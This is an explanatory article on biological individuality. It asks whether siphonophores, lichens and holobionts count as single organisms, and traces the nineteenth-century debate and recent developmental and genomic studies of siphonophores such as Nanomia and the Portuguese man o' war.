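# Siphonophores, lichens and holobionts as borderline organisms

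## What makes a living thing one organism?

In everyday use, an organism is one living body that feeds, grows and reproduces as a whole, such as a dog or an oak. Some living things are harder to count, because many small bodies live joined together as if they were one, or because a single body contains several species. Siphonophores, lichens and holobionts are among the best-known examples, and biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether each is one organism, several, or something in between.

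Siphonophores are marine relatives of jellyfish and corals. The most familiar is the Portuguese man o' war, *Physalia physalis*, which drifts at the surface of warm seas under a gas-filled float and trails long stinging tentacles. Zoologists describe it as a colony of zooids, although it looks like a single jellyfish. Zooids are attached bodies that each correspond to the whole body of a solitary relative. Some catch prey, others digest it, and others produce eggs or sperm. They all descend by budding from one fertilised egg, so the man o' war is a clonal collective whose members share nearly all their genes.

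A lichen is a fungus living with algae or with cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that photosynthesise. *Xanthoria parietina*, common on roofs and farmyard trees, forms leafy orange patches. Its main fungus, the mycobiont, builds most of the lichen's body, or thallus. Green algae inside the thallus, the photobiont, use sunlight to make sugar. The partners belong to separate lineages, so the lichen is a mixed-origin collective, and one partner can in principle gain at the other's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* describes a case for counting one living thing (the lichen), two (its partners) or three (the partners and the lichen).

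A holobiont is a host together with its microbes, such as a human being with gut bacteria. An adult has roughly 39 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, so the often-repeated ratio of ten to one is out of date. Most of these bacteria live in the large intestine, where they break down fibre that human enzymes cannot digest. The body's microbes together make up its microbiome. Many come from food, other people and the surroundings, and the mixture can change within days of a change in diet.

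### Five tests

In *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, Clarke (2010) listed thirteen criteria that biologists or philosophers had seriously proposed for telling an organism from a part of one or from a group. She wanted to show that the criteria conflict when applied to real cases. Her list includes four of the five tests that matter most here. She deliberately left out the fifth, functional integration.

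Functional integration means that the parts work together to keep the whole going, as a heart and lungs do. The criterion is very popular, but Clarke objects that almost everything alive is organised in some sense. A pit crew coordinates closely without being an organism. A liver cell regulates itself very well but is still only a part of one. Insects lose much of their internal organisation during metamorphosis, yet nobody thinks that they stop being organisms. The test settles few hard cases without some measure of how much integration is enough, and of what kind.

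Genetic uniformity looks like a more exact criterion. In 1992 biologists used it to identify a single fungus in Michigan that covered 15 hectares and weighed about 10,000 kilograms. The mycologist Clive Brasier replied that a fragmented clone with no definite boundary was not one individual. The ecologist Daniel Janzen had taken the genetic view further in 1977. Dandelions can make seeds without sex, and Janzen counted all the plants descended from one another this way as a single scattered dandelion. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Individuals*, objects that by this reasoning bacteria do not reproduce when they divide, and a resistant strain outgrowing a susceptible one in a dish containing a toxin would not count as natural selection. Genetic uniformity is also only approximate, since mutations accumulate with each cell division and make every large body a slight genetic mosaic.

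If an organism is instead defined by its development from one cell, each dandelion seed produces a new individual, even if its genes are the same as its parent's. This narrowing of the life cycle to a single cell, called a bottleneck, matters for evolution because a mutation in the first cell passes to every part of the body that grows from it. Genetic differences then lie mainly between bodies and hardly at all within them. Bottlenecks vary in width, however. A strawberry runner is narrower than the plant it will become, but it is many cells wide.

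Another test is shared reproduction, or "codispersal", in which the parts pass into the next generation together. A microbe that can reach the next generation only inside its host's offspring harms its own prospects by harming the host. Even so, the evolutionary interests of the parts rarely align perfectly. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria and are usually inherited only from the female parent. Many plants carry mitochondrial mutations that sterilise their male parts, along with nuclear genes that restore male fertility.

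Finally, some authors draw an organism's boundary around whatever its immune system tolerates, which can include resident microbes.

| Test | Portuguese man o' war | Orange lichen | Human with gut bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional integration | Yes | Yes | Partly: the bacteria help digestion, but the mixture changes |
| Genetic uniformity | Yes, apart from mutations | No | No |
| Development from one cell | Yes | No | No: only the human part does |
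| Shared reproduction | Yes | Varies with how the lichen spreads | Mostly no |
| Immune boundary | Presumably: zooids do not reject one another | Hard to apply: neither partner has an animal's immune system | Partly: the body tolerates many residents |

Zoologists call the man o' war, a siphonophore, a colony, but tests of genes and descent cannot distinguish a colony of clones from an ordinary body. Siphonophores are doubtful cases because each zooid resembles a complete animal. Lichens and holobionts fail any test of genetic uniformity because they combine different species, however closely the partners cooperate. Treating that test as decisive therefore rules them out as organisms without considering how the partners interact.

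### Cooperation and conflict

In *Problems of multi-species organisms* (2016), the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism by what its partners do, as a unit with "high cooperation and very low conflict among its parts". A malaria parasite and its host don't qualify, even though their physiologies interact at many points, because each has evolved to thwart the other.

Cooperation here requires that each party has evolved to benefit its partners. Queller and Strassmann added this condition to exclude organisms that are tricked into helping. For example, some ants steal the pupae of another species, and the stolen ants grow up to work peacefully for their captors. But the stolen workers' habits evolved to benefit relatives in their own species' nests, and their species tends to evolve ways of escaping capture.

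Cooperation and conflict vary separately. Queller and Strassmann illustrate this in their lecture slides, *What is an organism?*, with groups that have high cooperation or low conflict but not both. Ordinary aphids of one clone barely conflict, but they also do little for each other. Legumes and the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen cooperate a great deal but still have substantial conflicts. This definition is based on actual behaviour, so close kinship can't substitute for cooperation, though it may explain why parts cooperate.

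The definition does not require an organism to be a single species. Queller and Strassmann's main evidence is the cell of every animal and plant, which merges a host with the descendants of bacteria. They also point to sex, which combines the genes of two usually unrelated parents in one child. Those genes still cooperate closely, partly because meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, gives most of them an even chance of being passed on. The parts of an organism do not have to touch, either. Honeybees forage far from one another, but their colony has a strong division of labour and little open conflict, partly because workers eat the eggs other workers lay.

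*Beyond society* (2009), an earlier survey by the same two biologists, lists more traits that an organism can lack, including development from one cell and high relatedness. Their reason is partly methodological. If nearly all highly cooperative units turn out to be compact and to belong to one species, that would be a discovery in need of an explanation, and a definition that required those traits would hide it.

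The weak point is the word "very", which Queller and Strassmann don't quantify. They accept that some conflict remains even in undisputed organisms, where certain genes bias meiosis in their own favor. In practice, they hold unusual candidates to roughly the standard that familiar organisms meet. *Contextual organismality* raises a different objection, that plotting a group at a single point on a graph of cooperation and conflict makes it look static, although ecological conditions can strengthen or dissolve its unity.

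West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set a stricter standard. They require both negligible conflict and mutual dependence, meaning that parts which could once reproduce alone can now do so only within the larger unit. The two standards give different results for social aphids, clones in which some members serve as soldiers. In their slides, Queller and Strassmann class such a clone as a superorganism with disconnected parts. West and colleagues do not, because an aphid mother can still breed without her soldiers.

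### Unions of kin and of strangers

To explain how such thorough cooperation could evolve, Queller distinguishes two kinds of union. Fraternal unions join kin, as when cells form an animal body or bees form a colony. Egalitarian unions join non-kin, such as a host cell and the ancestor of its mitochondria.

The difference turns on relatedness: how far one member's genes predict those of its partners, relative to the population average. It is 1 within a clone, ignoring mutation, one half between full siblings in an ordinary sexual species, and 0 between members of a population paired at random. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton worked out, selection favours a costly act of help when

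*rB* > *C*,

where *r* is relatedness, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success. Help that costs one offspring pays between full siblings if it brings the recipient more than two extra. Within a clone it pays if it brings more than one. A part of a fraternal union can therefore give up breeding altogether. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but copies of its genes get there through eggs or sperm.

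An alga is not related to its fungal partner, so the fungus's spores do not pass on the alga's genes. Each partner in an egalitarian union must therefore keep some reproduction of its own, or its lineage ends. "Egalitarian" means only that each partner still reproduces; the shares may be very unequal. The initial benefit of joining also differs. Kin start out alike and gain at first from numbers, whereas unrelated partners can bring complementary abilities from the beginning, as an alga brings photosynthesis to a fungus that cannot make its own food.

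Egalitarian unions between species grow out of symbiosis, the close and lasting coexistence of different species, whether it helps or harms them, so a tapeworm and its host are in symbiosis. A mutualism is a symbiosis in which each partner gains more than it loses. Mutualisms are very common, but Queller and Strassmann stress that few become organisms.

Whether a host and its symbionts count as one organism depends largely on how the symbionts reach the host. In vertical transmission, a symbiont passes from parent to offspring, as the bacterium *Buchnera* passes from a mother aphid into her eggs. In horizontal transmission, a host acquires the symbiont from the environment or from unrelated hosts. A vertically transmitted symbiont relies on its host's reproduction to persist. A horizontally transmitted symbiont can persist elsewhere, so selection may favour traits that help it there at the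 present host's expense.

### Darwinian individuals

Queller and Strassmann identify organisms by a result of natural selection, whereas Godfrey-Smith starts with the things selection can act on. His "Darwinian individuals" belong to a population whose members vary, pass on their traits to their offspring, and differ in how successfully they reproduce. Genes and chromosomes qualify even though cells copy them, so the category includes things that are not considered organisms.

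Collectives are harder to judge, because a group may grow or break apart without truly reproducing. Godfrey-Smith scores them as low, intermediate or high on three features: a bottleneck, a division between parts that breed and parts that do not, and overall integration. Humans score high on all three. An oak has a much weaker division between breeding and non-breeding parts. Slime moulds, whose separate cells crowd together to form a fruiting body, have some of that division but no single-cell bottleneck. As a collective becomes a clearer reproducer, its parts usually lose much of their own capacity to evolve. Human cells still mutate and compete, but cells other than eggs and sperm pass nothing to the next generation, even if they outcompete their neighbours.

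Godfrey-Smith explores a different sense of "organism", in which an organism is a metabolic unit, a system of diverse parts that uses energy to maintain itself, and need not reproduce. A person and their gut bacteria might then form an organism without forming a Darwinian individual, because the human and bacterial lineages each continue but the combination forms anew in each generation. By Queller and Strassmann's definition, the same partnership is a poor candidate for an organism, since partners can share a metabolism without having evolved to serve each other. Part of the disagreement over holobionts is therefore about what "organism" means. "Biological individual" is a useful wider term for anything alive that can be counted as one, whichever of these senses of "organism" it satisfies.

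### Does biology need one concept?

One response to the many definitions of an organism is to stop looking for the right one. In *Ontological Butchery* (2000), the philosopher Jack Wilson argued that biology lacks a single concept that separates organisms from everything else because its most important questions about organisms do not depend on having one.

Clarke replies that evolutionary biologists have to count individuals. Fitness is, roughly, an individual's contribution of offspring to later generations. To learn whether a mutation is spreading, a biologist must sample each individual only once and know which generation it belongs to. Clarke considers the alternative of analysing the genes in random samples of living tissue and repeating this later, but choosing the interval already requires some idea of what a life is in that species. An interval of ten years might miss any change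 in a tree that lives for centuries, and would skip over many rises and falls in the mutation's frequency in a short-lived insect.

This shows that a study of fitness needs a unit to count, but not that every study needs the same one. A stand of quaking aspen can have thousands of trunks growing from a common root system. Someone who counts trunks will record new trunks as reproduction, while someone who counts root systems will record them as growth. Either count can be useful if it is used consistently.

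Pepper and Herron (2008), in *Does Biology Need an Organism Concept?*, accept something close to this. They agree with Wilson on many questions, and they think that within one species, changing the definition changes the question more than the answer. Their case for the concept rests on comparisons between species. For example, a biologist testing whether some feature of the environment correlates with long life could record a coral's lifespan as that of one polyp or of the whole colony, and the choice may affect the correlation. The bacterium *Carsonella*, which lives inside insects, had the smallest genome then known for any organism, but only if it counts as an organism and not as part of the insect.

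Clarke wants someone to decide between the rival definitions. Pepper and Herron would let several coexist, as biologists already do with definitions of species, provided each author states which one they are using. One of their examples is the man o' war, which a researcher studying why animals become social could count as either an extremely social colony or a single animal with no social life.

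## Why did nineteenth-century zoologists disagree about siphonophores?

Jellyfish and their relatives come in two body forms. A polyp is a hollow tube with a mouth at one end, usually inside a ring of tentacles, and it often stays fixed to one spot. The freshwater *Hydra* is a single polyp, and most corals are colonies of polyps. A medusa is the familiar jellyfish, a soft bell that swims by squeezing out water, with its mouth on a stalk in the middle. Many species take both forms. In hydroids, which grow on the sea floor like small branching plants, a colony of polyps typically buds off medusae that swim away and produce eggs and sperm. The fertilised eggs grow into new polyps.

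Many siphonophores have a long stem with a gas float at the top, a column of swimming bells below it, and then feeding tubes, tentacles, reproductive bodies and protective flaps called bracts. These parts look like organs, since each does one job and they share food through a common cavity. But a swimming bell has the muscular lining and four radiating canals of a medusa, though it lacks the mouth stalk. A feeding tube has a mouth and a stomach, like a polyp, but it also resembles the mouth stalk of a medusa.

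Some zoologists, starting with Johann Friedrich Eschscholtz in 1829, thought a siphonophore was a single medusa-like animal that had multiplied its organs. From the 1840s, others argued that it was a colony whose members had taken different forms as they divided up the work. In *System der Siphonophoren auf phylogenetischer Grundlage entworfen* (1888), Ernst Haeckel called these the poly-organ and poly-person theories. He used "person" to mean a complete polyp or medusa.

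### Leuckart's division of labour

Haeckel dated the colony theory to Carl Vogt in 1847, and Vogt published a book on "animal states" in 1851. That same year, Rudolf Leuckart made a general argument for the theory in a pamphlet on what he called the polymorphism of individuals. Nyhart and Lidgard (2011), in *Individuals at the Center of Biology*, translated the pamphlet into English and traced the debate around it.

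Leuckart used the term polymorphism to mean that members of one species take different forms to suit different tasks. He began with familiar cases, such as males and females dividing the work of reproduction, and worker bees taking over foraging and the care of the young. Animals that live apart can specialise only to a limited extent, because each must still keep itself alive. In a colony with a shared body cavity, food that one member catches reaches all the others, so a member does not need to eat at all. Leuckart compared this to a communist state with no rich, poor or idle members. The French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards had used the division of labour since 1827 to explain the organs within one body, and Leuckart applied it to the members of a colony.

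Leuckart's evidence came partly from development. The parts of a siphonophore all start as small hollow bumps that open into the common cavity. A bump that gains a mouth and tentacles becomes a feeding body, while others grow into bells or stay as simple sacs. He also compared the fully formed parts. A medusa without its feeding apparatus is very like a swimming bell, and the bell hangs from the colony by the centre of its dome, as a budding medusa does.

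The reproductive bodies strengthened the comparison. Some remain attached as little sacs of eggs or sperm, and others grow mouths and bells and swim away. Zoologists had classified some of these free medusae far from the colonies that produced them. Leuckart had once regarded the attached sacs as organs but changed his mind, partly because the same parent body could produce either form.

Leuckart also cited an experiment by the Italian naturalist Filippo Cavolini, who hung pieces of hydroid colonies freely in water. After several weeks the rootlets had grown mouths and tentacles, and Cavolini could also make young branches grow into rootlets. Leuckart concluded that the rootlets were individuals too. But the experiment shows only that a rootlet can become a feeding polyp, not that an ordinary rootlet already counts as an individual, and it was done on hydroids rather than siphonophores.

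Zoologists knew of small drifting siphonophores called Eudoxiae, each with a single feeding tube. In the spring of 1853, Carl Gegenbaur discovered that these were groups of bodies that had broken off the stem of longer siphonophores. Another zoologist found the same thing independently, as Haeckel recounted in his 1888 report for *The Voyage of H.M.S. Challenger*. Parts that can break off and go on living seem more like members of a colony than like organs. But each Eudoxia was a group of different bodies, so the discovery did not show that a single bell or feeding tube was an animal.

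### Huxley's single egg

The English biologist T. H. Huxley reached a different count in his 1852 lecture *Upon Animal Individuality*. He too began with reproductive bodies. In *Hydra*, eggs develop in a simple bulge on the polyp's side. In siphonophores and their relatives, the corresponding part ranges from a similar bulge to a free-swimming medusa.

Huxley extended the series to salps, transparent barrel-shaped animals that drift in the open sea. A solitary salp buds off a chain of others, and each member of the chain carries an egg that grows into a new solitary salp. The members of the chain have their own guts, nerves and circulation. But Huxley argued that they stand in the same relation to the solitary salp as the egg-bearing bulge does to *Hydra*. Either the bulge is therefore an individual animal or a salp that feeds and swims by itself is an organ, and both conclusions seemed absurd.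 (Salps are closer relatives of vertebrates than of jellyfish, so the comparison works for their place in the life cycle but not for shared ancestry.)

Huxley thought zoologists could settle the dispute by deciding what "individual" means. If anything that grows as a bud is an individual, then so are the tentacles of *Hydra* and the legs of a lobster. Requiring the bud to live independently doesn't solve the problem, because the male argonaut, a relative of the octopus, detaches one of its arms during reproduction, and the arm then lives separately. Huxley thought nobody would call that arm an animal.

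Instead he defined the individual by a whole life, which he compared to one beat of a pendulum. A beat is the full series of positions between one rest and the next, and an animal is likewise the full series of forms that grow from a single fertilised egg. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are one individual. So are a young starfish and the larva that produced it, even though part of the larva can survive for a time after the two separate. By this definition, an individual can consist of several bodies at once.

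For much of the year, female aphids give birth without mating, which Huxley classed as a kind of internal budding. In his view, all the aphids descended from one fertilised egg, up to the next round of sexual reproduction, therefore make up a single individual, however many plants they have spread to. He called the separate forms zooids, a word he had coined the year before. According to an editors' note to Darwin's letter to Huxley of 17 July 1851, Huxley meant a form that lives independently but is only one of several that develop from one egg. Zoologists now also use the word for the attached members of a colony.

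Budding plants raise the same issue. *Life is not easily bounded* (Skillings 2017) applies the criterion to a strawberry patch that has spread by runners from one seed. The patch is one individual, even after a gardener cuts the runners. Janzen treats scattered dandelions as one individual for the same reason. Leuckart instead treated each shoot as an individual and the plant as a colony. The German pathologist Rudolf Virchow wrote in 1859 that botanists had variously identified the individual as the whole plant, the branch, the leaf or bud, and the cell, all with weighty reasons.

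Huxley's rule, which counts everything that grows from one fertilised egg as one individual, gives a definite answer for most animals, but not always a natural one. On a strict reading, identical twins are one individual because they come from the same egg. A siphonophore is also one individual under this rule, but that individual includes any reproductive bodies that have already swum away.

### Haeckel's colony of medusae

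Haeckel thought that evolution could resolve the dispute. He had studied siphonophore embryos in the Canary Islands in 1866–67, and later received the specimens collected on HMS *Challenger*'s voyage round the world. Winsor notes in *A Historical Consideration of the Siphonophores* (1972) that Haeckel's *Report on the Siphonophoræ* (1888) implies that only an evolutionist could see what was wrong with the older ideas.

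Haeckel believed that embryos repeat the forms of their ancestors, so he treated the form of the siphonophore larva as evidence of its ancestry. If the larva is a simple medusa, siphonophores descend from medusae and inherited a single bell, which they later multiplied. On the rival theory, the ancestor was a colony of polyps with no bell of its own, and any likeness between the larva and a medusa arose later.

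He decided that the larva was a medusa. But he did not conclude that the adult was one, because he thought that the larva budded off further medusae and so became a colony. In many of these the organs had drifted apart along the stem. Haeckel called such a set of organs a medusome. In a Eudoxia, for example, he took the bract to be the bell of a sterile medusa, with the feeding tube as its mouth stalk and a tentacle completing the set. The parts could also multiply without adding new members, so a row of bells might include spares. Haeckel compared the three theories part by part:

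| Part | One animal with many organs | Colony of polyps and medusae | Haeckel's colony of medusae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming bell | One of many bells belonging to a single medusa | A medusa that has lost its feeding parts | A displaced bell, or a spare |
| Bract | A modified bell of the same medusa | A medusa reduced to its bell | Usually a displaced bell |
| Feeding tube | One of many mouth stalks | A complete polyp | The mouth stalk of one medusa in the colony |

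This was a compromise, and Haeckel said the truth lay between the two older theories. Carl Claus had already tried to unite them, and he pointed out his recent attempt in *On the organism of the Siphonophora and their phylogenetic derivation* (1889).

Haeckel's argument depended heavily on his rule about embryos, which biologists no longer accept as a general law. Larvae also have to survive, so they can evolve features that no adult ancestor had. He also exaggerated the contrast between the possible ancestors. Polyp colonies such as hydroids bud off medusae, and an ancestor of that kind could have kept some of them attached as swimming bells without being descended from a solitary medusa.

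### *Velella* and *Porpita*

Haeckel classified two other floating animals as siphonophores. *Porpita*, the blue button, is a round disc with a fringe of what look like tentacles. *Velella* is oval and has a transparent sail. *A review of the siphonophore species mentioned in Haeckel's (1888b) Challenger Monograph* counts 204 siphonophore species in his list and another 36 in the group that includes *Porpita* and *Velella*.

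The youngest larvae of one group of siphonophores fitted Haeckel's theory well. They had a regular bell with eight tentacles around the rim, much like an ordinary small medusa. The larvae of other siphonophores were two-sided and had a single tentacle. Haeckel inferred that the two groups came from different kinds of medusa, so even on his own account, siphonophores did not all share one siphonophore ancestor.

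Zoologists now place *Velella* and *Porpita* outside the siphonophores, in the family Porpitidae, which belongs to another branch of the hydrozoans, the larger group that also includes hydroids. They recognise only one species of each. For *Zooid arrangement and colony growth in Porpita porpita*, Oguchi, Maeno and colleagues (2025) collected more than 267 blue buttons in Japan and examined 27 well-preserved ones in detail. Each had a single feeding polyp in the centre, however large the disc was, surrounded by reproductive polyps that bud off medusae and a fringe of tentacle-like polyps. New fringe polyps grow along the edge, while new reproductive polyps can appear across much of the underside and increase faster as the colony widens.

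The blue button is therefore a colony of polyps, and its ancestors probably lived on the sea floor or attached to other organisms. Its resemblance to a siphonophore evolved separately.

### Facts and the word "individual"

Zoologists disagreed about whether *Velella* is a siphonophore and what the parts of a siphonophore correspond to. Both were questions about descent that better evidence could answer. Zoologists now describe siphonophores as colonies of polyp-like and medusa-like zooids, which supports Leuckart's comparisons over Haeckel's attempt to derive the feeding tubes from medusae. Leuckart was wrong about some details, since a single siphonophore bud can subdivide into a series of zooids. Nyhart and Lidgard think this still fits his broader view that the different zooids have similar beginnings. They add that some medusa-like parts remain difficult to interpret.

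Huxley and Leuckart disagreed about how many individuals a siphonophore contains, though they agreed on many of the relevant facts. Both knew that the parts arise by budding, and both saw a series running from attached egg sacs to free medusae. Dissecting more siphonophores could not have shown either of them to be wrong, because they used different models of an individual. Leuckart used the free medusa and extended the word "individual" to the attached bodies. Huxley used the product of one egg, which made the free medusa only a part of an individual.

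Even a complete family tree would not settle whether a siphonophore's swimming bell is an organ or an individual animal. Biologists treat mitochondria as parts of cells despite their bacterial ancestry. Similarly, a swimming bell could descend from a free-swimming medusa and still be an organ now, if an organ is a part that serves a larger body.

Haeckel had met the same difficulty in 1862 in radiolarians, single-celled plankton that sometimes join into colonies. He could not decide whether such a colony was many individuals or one individual with many copies of an organ. *The concept of the 'organic individual' in Haeckel's writings* (Rieppel, 2019) describes how he later distinguished individuals of form, of function and of descent. A swimming bell can then be an individual in form, because it has the structure of a medusa, while only the whole siphonophore is an individual in function.

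As with the aspen's trunks and roots, what to count as one individual depends on the study. Skillings asks whether a *Hydra* is the counterpart of a whole siphonophore or of one of its zooids. A zoologist comparing mouths and stomachs would compare the *Hydra* with a single zooid, while someone counting the results of sexual reproduction would count the whole colony and any medusae it has released as one individual.

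## How do the bodies in a siphonophore differ, and can any live alone?

Much of what biologists know about siphonophore growth comes from *Nanomia*, a slender colony that can be about 15 centimetres long and hangs in the water from a small float. Many of the animals they study come from the Pacific coast of North America. Older papers call these animals *Nanomia bijuga*, but in 2024 zoologists recognised them as a separate species, *Nanomia septata*.

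### From one body to many

*Stem cells in Nanomia bijuga (Siphonophora)* (Siebert, Goetz and colleagues, 2015) gives a timeline of the life cycle. The fertilised egg grows into a simple larva. On the second day a tentacle starts to bud, and half a day later a float is forming at the end opposite the mouth. After a week, a single feeding body with two tentacles hangs below the float. By about day 20, new zooids are budding from one side of this body. The first body, which is the only zooid in *Nanomia* that ever lives alone, then lengthens and becomes the stem that carries all the others.

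Later zooids come from two growth zones. One, just below the float, makes only swimming bells, and the other, below the bells, makes the rest of the zooids. A single bud in this lower zone divides into several smaller buds, which grow into the different members of one group, or cormidium. In *Nanomia* a cormidium has one feeding body, several palpons (reduced feeding bodies), some bracts, and clusters of male and female reproductive bodies. The stem keeps lengthening and carries each group away as the next one forms, so zooids are older the farther they are from the growth zone. Most other colonial animals bud in many places and have a much less regular layout.

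Siebert and colleagues looked for the stem cells behind this pattern. They stained colonies for the activity of five genes that mark stem cells in related animals. Some of these genes are also active in developing eggs and sperm, so the researchers also examined the cells' shapes. The stem cells were concentrated in the growth zones and the youngest buds. In older zooids they remained only in small areas, such as the base of the tentacle, and none were detected in the stem between maturing zooids.

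*Hydractinia*, a related colony that lives on the sea floor, has stem cells throughout and can grow at many sites. That may be why pieces of hydroid can change so freely, as Cavolini's rootlets did when they grew mouths. An old stretch of *Nanomia* stem probably can't do the same, although this is inferred from where its stem cells are, not from regrowth experiments.

### What each part does

*Nanomia* has five main kinds of zooid. The table draws on two surveys of siphonophores as a whole, Mapstone's *Global Diversity and Review of Siphonophorae* (2014) and Munro, Siebert and colleagues' *Improved phylogenetic resolution within Siphonophora (Cnidaria) with implications for trait evolution* (2018).

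| Zooid | Body form | Work in the colony | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming bell | A medusa without a mouth stalk | Pushes the colony along by squeezing out water | Feed, or make eggs or sperm |
| Feeding body | A polyp with one long, branched tentacle | Catches, swallows and digests prey | Swim, or make eggs or sperm |
| Palpon | A reduced feeding body | Helps to digest food and circulate fluid, and may sense or excrete | Catch and swallow prey, or make eggs or sperm |
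| Bract | A much reduced flap of jelly | Shields other zooids and helps the colony to float | Feed, or make eggs or sperm |
| Reproductive body | A reduced medusa | Makes eggs or sperm | Feed |

These jobs can move from one kind of zooid to another as species evolve. *Physophora*, for example, has lost its bracts. Its enlarged palpons surround the other feeding and reproductive zooids and move together to deliver a powerful sting.

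The float is missing from the table because it is not a zooid. Every zooid after the first begins as a bud, but the float forms when one end of the larva folds inwards to make a pocket, so it is part of the original larval body. Some nineteenth-century zoologists mistook it for a modified medusa. A gland in the float's wall fills it with carbon monoxide, and *Nanomia* lets out bubbles through a pore as it rises and the gas expands. One large group of siphonophores, the calycophorans, has lost the float. They stay up because the jelly in their bells and bracts contains less sulphate, which is heavy, than seawater does.

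### One gut and a shared nervous system

Digested food reaches the zooids through the hollow stem, which also carries the nerves that coordinate the bells. *Nanomia septata* has up to 20 bells in two columns. The bells contract one at a time or in blocks while the colony fishes with its tentacles spread, and all together when it escapes. The colony swims backwards if touched near the float and forwards if touched among the feeding bodies. Each bell steers by shaping the muscular flap around its opening into a nozzle that points up or down.

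*Structure and function of the nervous system in the stem* (Norekian and Meech, 2026) describes how nerves connect the stem to the bells. Two giant nerve fibres run the length of the stem, one beside each column of bells, and join a finer network that extends to the base of every bell. There the network meets a cluster of 40 to 50 nerve cells, from which a single nerve runs to a ring around the bell's rim. Cutting this nerve stops communication between the bell and the colony. But the ring appears to contain its own pacemaker cells, so a bell can also start its own contractions.

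Norekian and Meech gave small electric shocks to single bells and filmed the results. When they stimulated the lowest bell, it began to move after 16 to 44 milliseconds, and if the excitation spread, the more distant bells followed at about 73 milliseconds. Often the excitation did not spread. Shocks to one bell in the middle of the column set off a local response 41 times and a general one 15 times.

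Norekian and Meech suggest that signals have to build up before they spread, and that several bells may contribute. After one colony shed a bell, excitation still travelled down the stem, but the signal for reverse swimming failed.

A bell's work also depends on its age. New bells form next to the float and push the older ones down the stem. *Multi-jet propulsion organized by clonal development in a colonial siphonophore* (Costello, 2015) found that the young bells turn the colony while the older ones provide thrust.

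*Nanomia* readily sheds bells when someone handles it. A shed bell has muscles, nerves and a pacemaker, but it has no mouth, so it cannot replace the energy it uses. The colony can survive the loss. Mapstone cites work in which three Mediterranean species of another siphonophore, *Sulculeolaria*, regrew their bells two or even three times.

### How the man o' war differs

*Physalia*, the man o' war, has a large float that catches the wind, but no long stem or column of swimming bells. The zooids hang from the underside of the float, in a region that probably corresponds to the stem of other siphonophores.

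The Portuguese man of war's feeding bodies are unusual because all but the first to form lack tentacles. The tentacles, up to 30 metres long, belong to separate zooids called tentacular palpons, which have no mouths. The zoologist A. K. Totton, who described the animal's anatomy in detail in 1960, thought the palpon was an overgrown part of a feeding body. For *Morphology and development of the Portuguese man of war, Physalia physalis* (2019), Munro, Vue and colleagues made three-dimensional images of preserved larvae and young colonies and found that the palpon grows from its own bud, on its own stalk. They concluded that an ancestral feeding body with both a mouth and a tentacle had given rise to two kinds of zooid.

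As a result, neither kind can both catch and eat a fish. When a tentacle pulls one up, the feeding bodies writhe and open their mouths. Observers have seen more than 50 of them cover a 10-centimetre fish. The feeding bodies release enzymes that digest the fish from the outside, and the products pass into the cavity the whole colony shares.

The man o' war also buds differently from *Nanomia*. Its feeding bodies, tentacular palpons and reproductive branches arise from separate buds, whereas *Nanomia* forms a whole cormidium by dividing a single bud. The man o' war's buds form groups of three, and new groups appear at the base of older ones. The colony grows in three directions, so it looks tangled when mature, although the order is clear in young colonies. Each colony is either male or female, while *Nanomia* has both sexes on one stem. Nobody has watched a man o' war larva develop, so biologists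 have worked out the early sequence by comparing preserved specimens of different sizes.

### One genome, several kinds of body

The zooids are clones, so the differences between them must come mainly from how they use their genes. For *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora* (2022), Munro, Zapata and colleagues dissected up to five common kinds of zooid, along with the float, from seven species. They sequenced the RNA in each sample to estimate how active each gene was. Within a species, gene activity depended more on the kind of zooid than on which colony it came from, even though the colonies were collected at different depths and on different dates. Genes for digestion were especially active in feeding zooids, and genes for cell division and sperm tails were especially active in male reproductive zooids.

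Munro and colleagues also compared zooids across species, using the activity of 3,174 genes shared by the four best-sampled species. At first the samples grouped by species, perhaps because the method detects the same gene more efficiently in some species than in others. To correct for this possible bias, the researchers divided each measurement by the activity of the same gene in that species' mature feeding bodies. The samples then grouped mostly by kind of zooid.

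The same data can show whether zooids classed separately differ in gene activity. In the man o' war, 976 genes were more active in the tentacular palpon than in the feeding body, and 606 were less active. *Bargmannia elongata* has white and yellow feeding bodies, but only 44 genes differed in activity between them. In *Agalma elegans*, just three genes differed in activity between two supposed kinds of palpon found in different positions. A zooid's position in the colony is therefore weak evidence that it is a separate kind.

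In July 2026, Ahuja, Schultz and colleagues published the genome of a single *Nanomia septata* colony in *Siphonophore genome structure and the evolution of functional specialization*. They identified 26,323 protein-coding genes and used them to reanalyse the earlier *Nanomia* measurements. The activity of 3,816 genes, about one in seven, differed among zooid tissues. For 3,782 of these, the difference was specific to one type of zooid, most often mature female reproductive bodies or developing swimming bells.

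These totals are provisional because, on average, only 41 per cent of the RNA fragments matched the new reference, and the researchers' cautious list of genes may leave some out.

The swimming bells grouped with the male and female reproductive bodies in their gene activity, as expected of modified medusae, and the feeding bodies grouped with the palpons. But the float, which is not a zooid, also grouped with the bells and reproductive bodies. Similar gene activity therefore does not show that a part is a zooid. How the part develops is better evidence.

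Ahuja and colleagues found no feature of the genome clearly tied to the complexity of the colony. *Nanomia septata* has 60 genes in the homeobox family, which helps to control body layout, while other hydrozoans have roughly 60 to 80, so extra copies of these genes do not seem to explain the complexity. Among genes used in the same zooid, only those active in male reproductive bodies, including genes for making sperm, were clustered in the genome, where they might share controls. Such clusters are not unique to siphonophores.

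Genome size does not explain the colony either. *Nanomia septata* has a large genome of about 1.7 billion DNA letters, while *Nanomia bijuga* has only about 0.7 billion, yet the two are so alike that zoologists long treated them as one species. Differences in the DNA that switches genes on and off could still be responsible, since researchers looked mainly at gene families and gene positions.

The loss of a gene, *Hox1*, may explain why the man o' war has no free-swimming medusa. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Portuguese man-of-war genome reveals the genetic basis of medusa loss*, found that *Physalia utriculus* lacks this gene. When they reduced the gene's activity in two other species, medusae developed abnormally, but both species were true jellyfish, which are only distant relatives of siphonophores. *Nanomia septata* still has a gene from the same family, *Cnox-1*, yet its medusae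 also stay attached. The loss of *Hox1* may therefore matter in the man o' war without explaining why medusae stay attached in other siphonophores.

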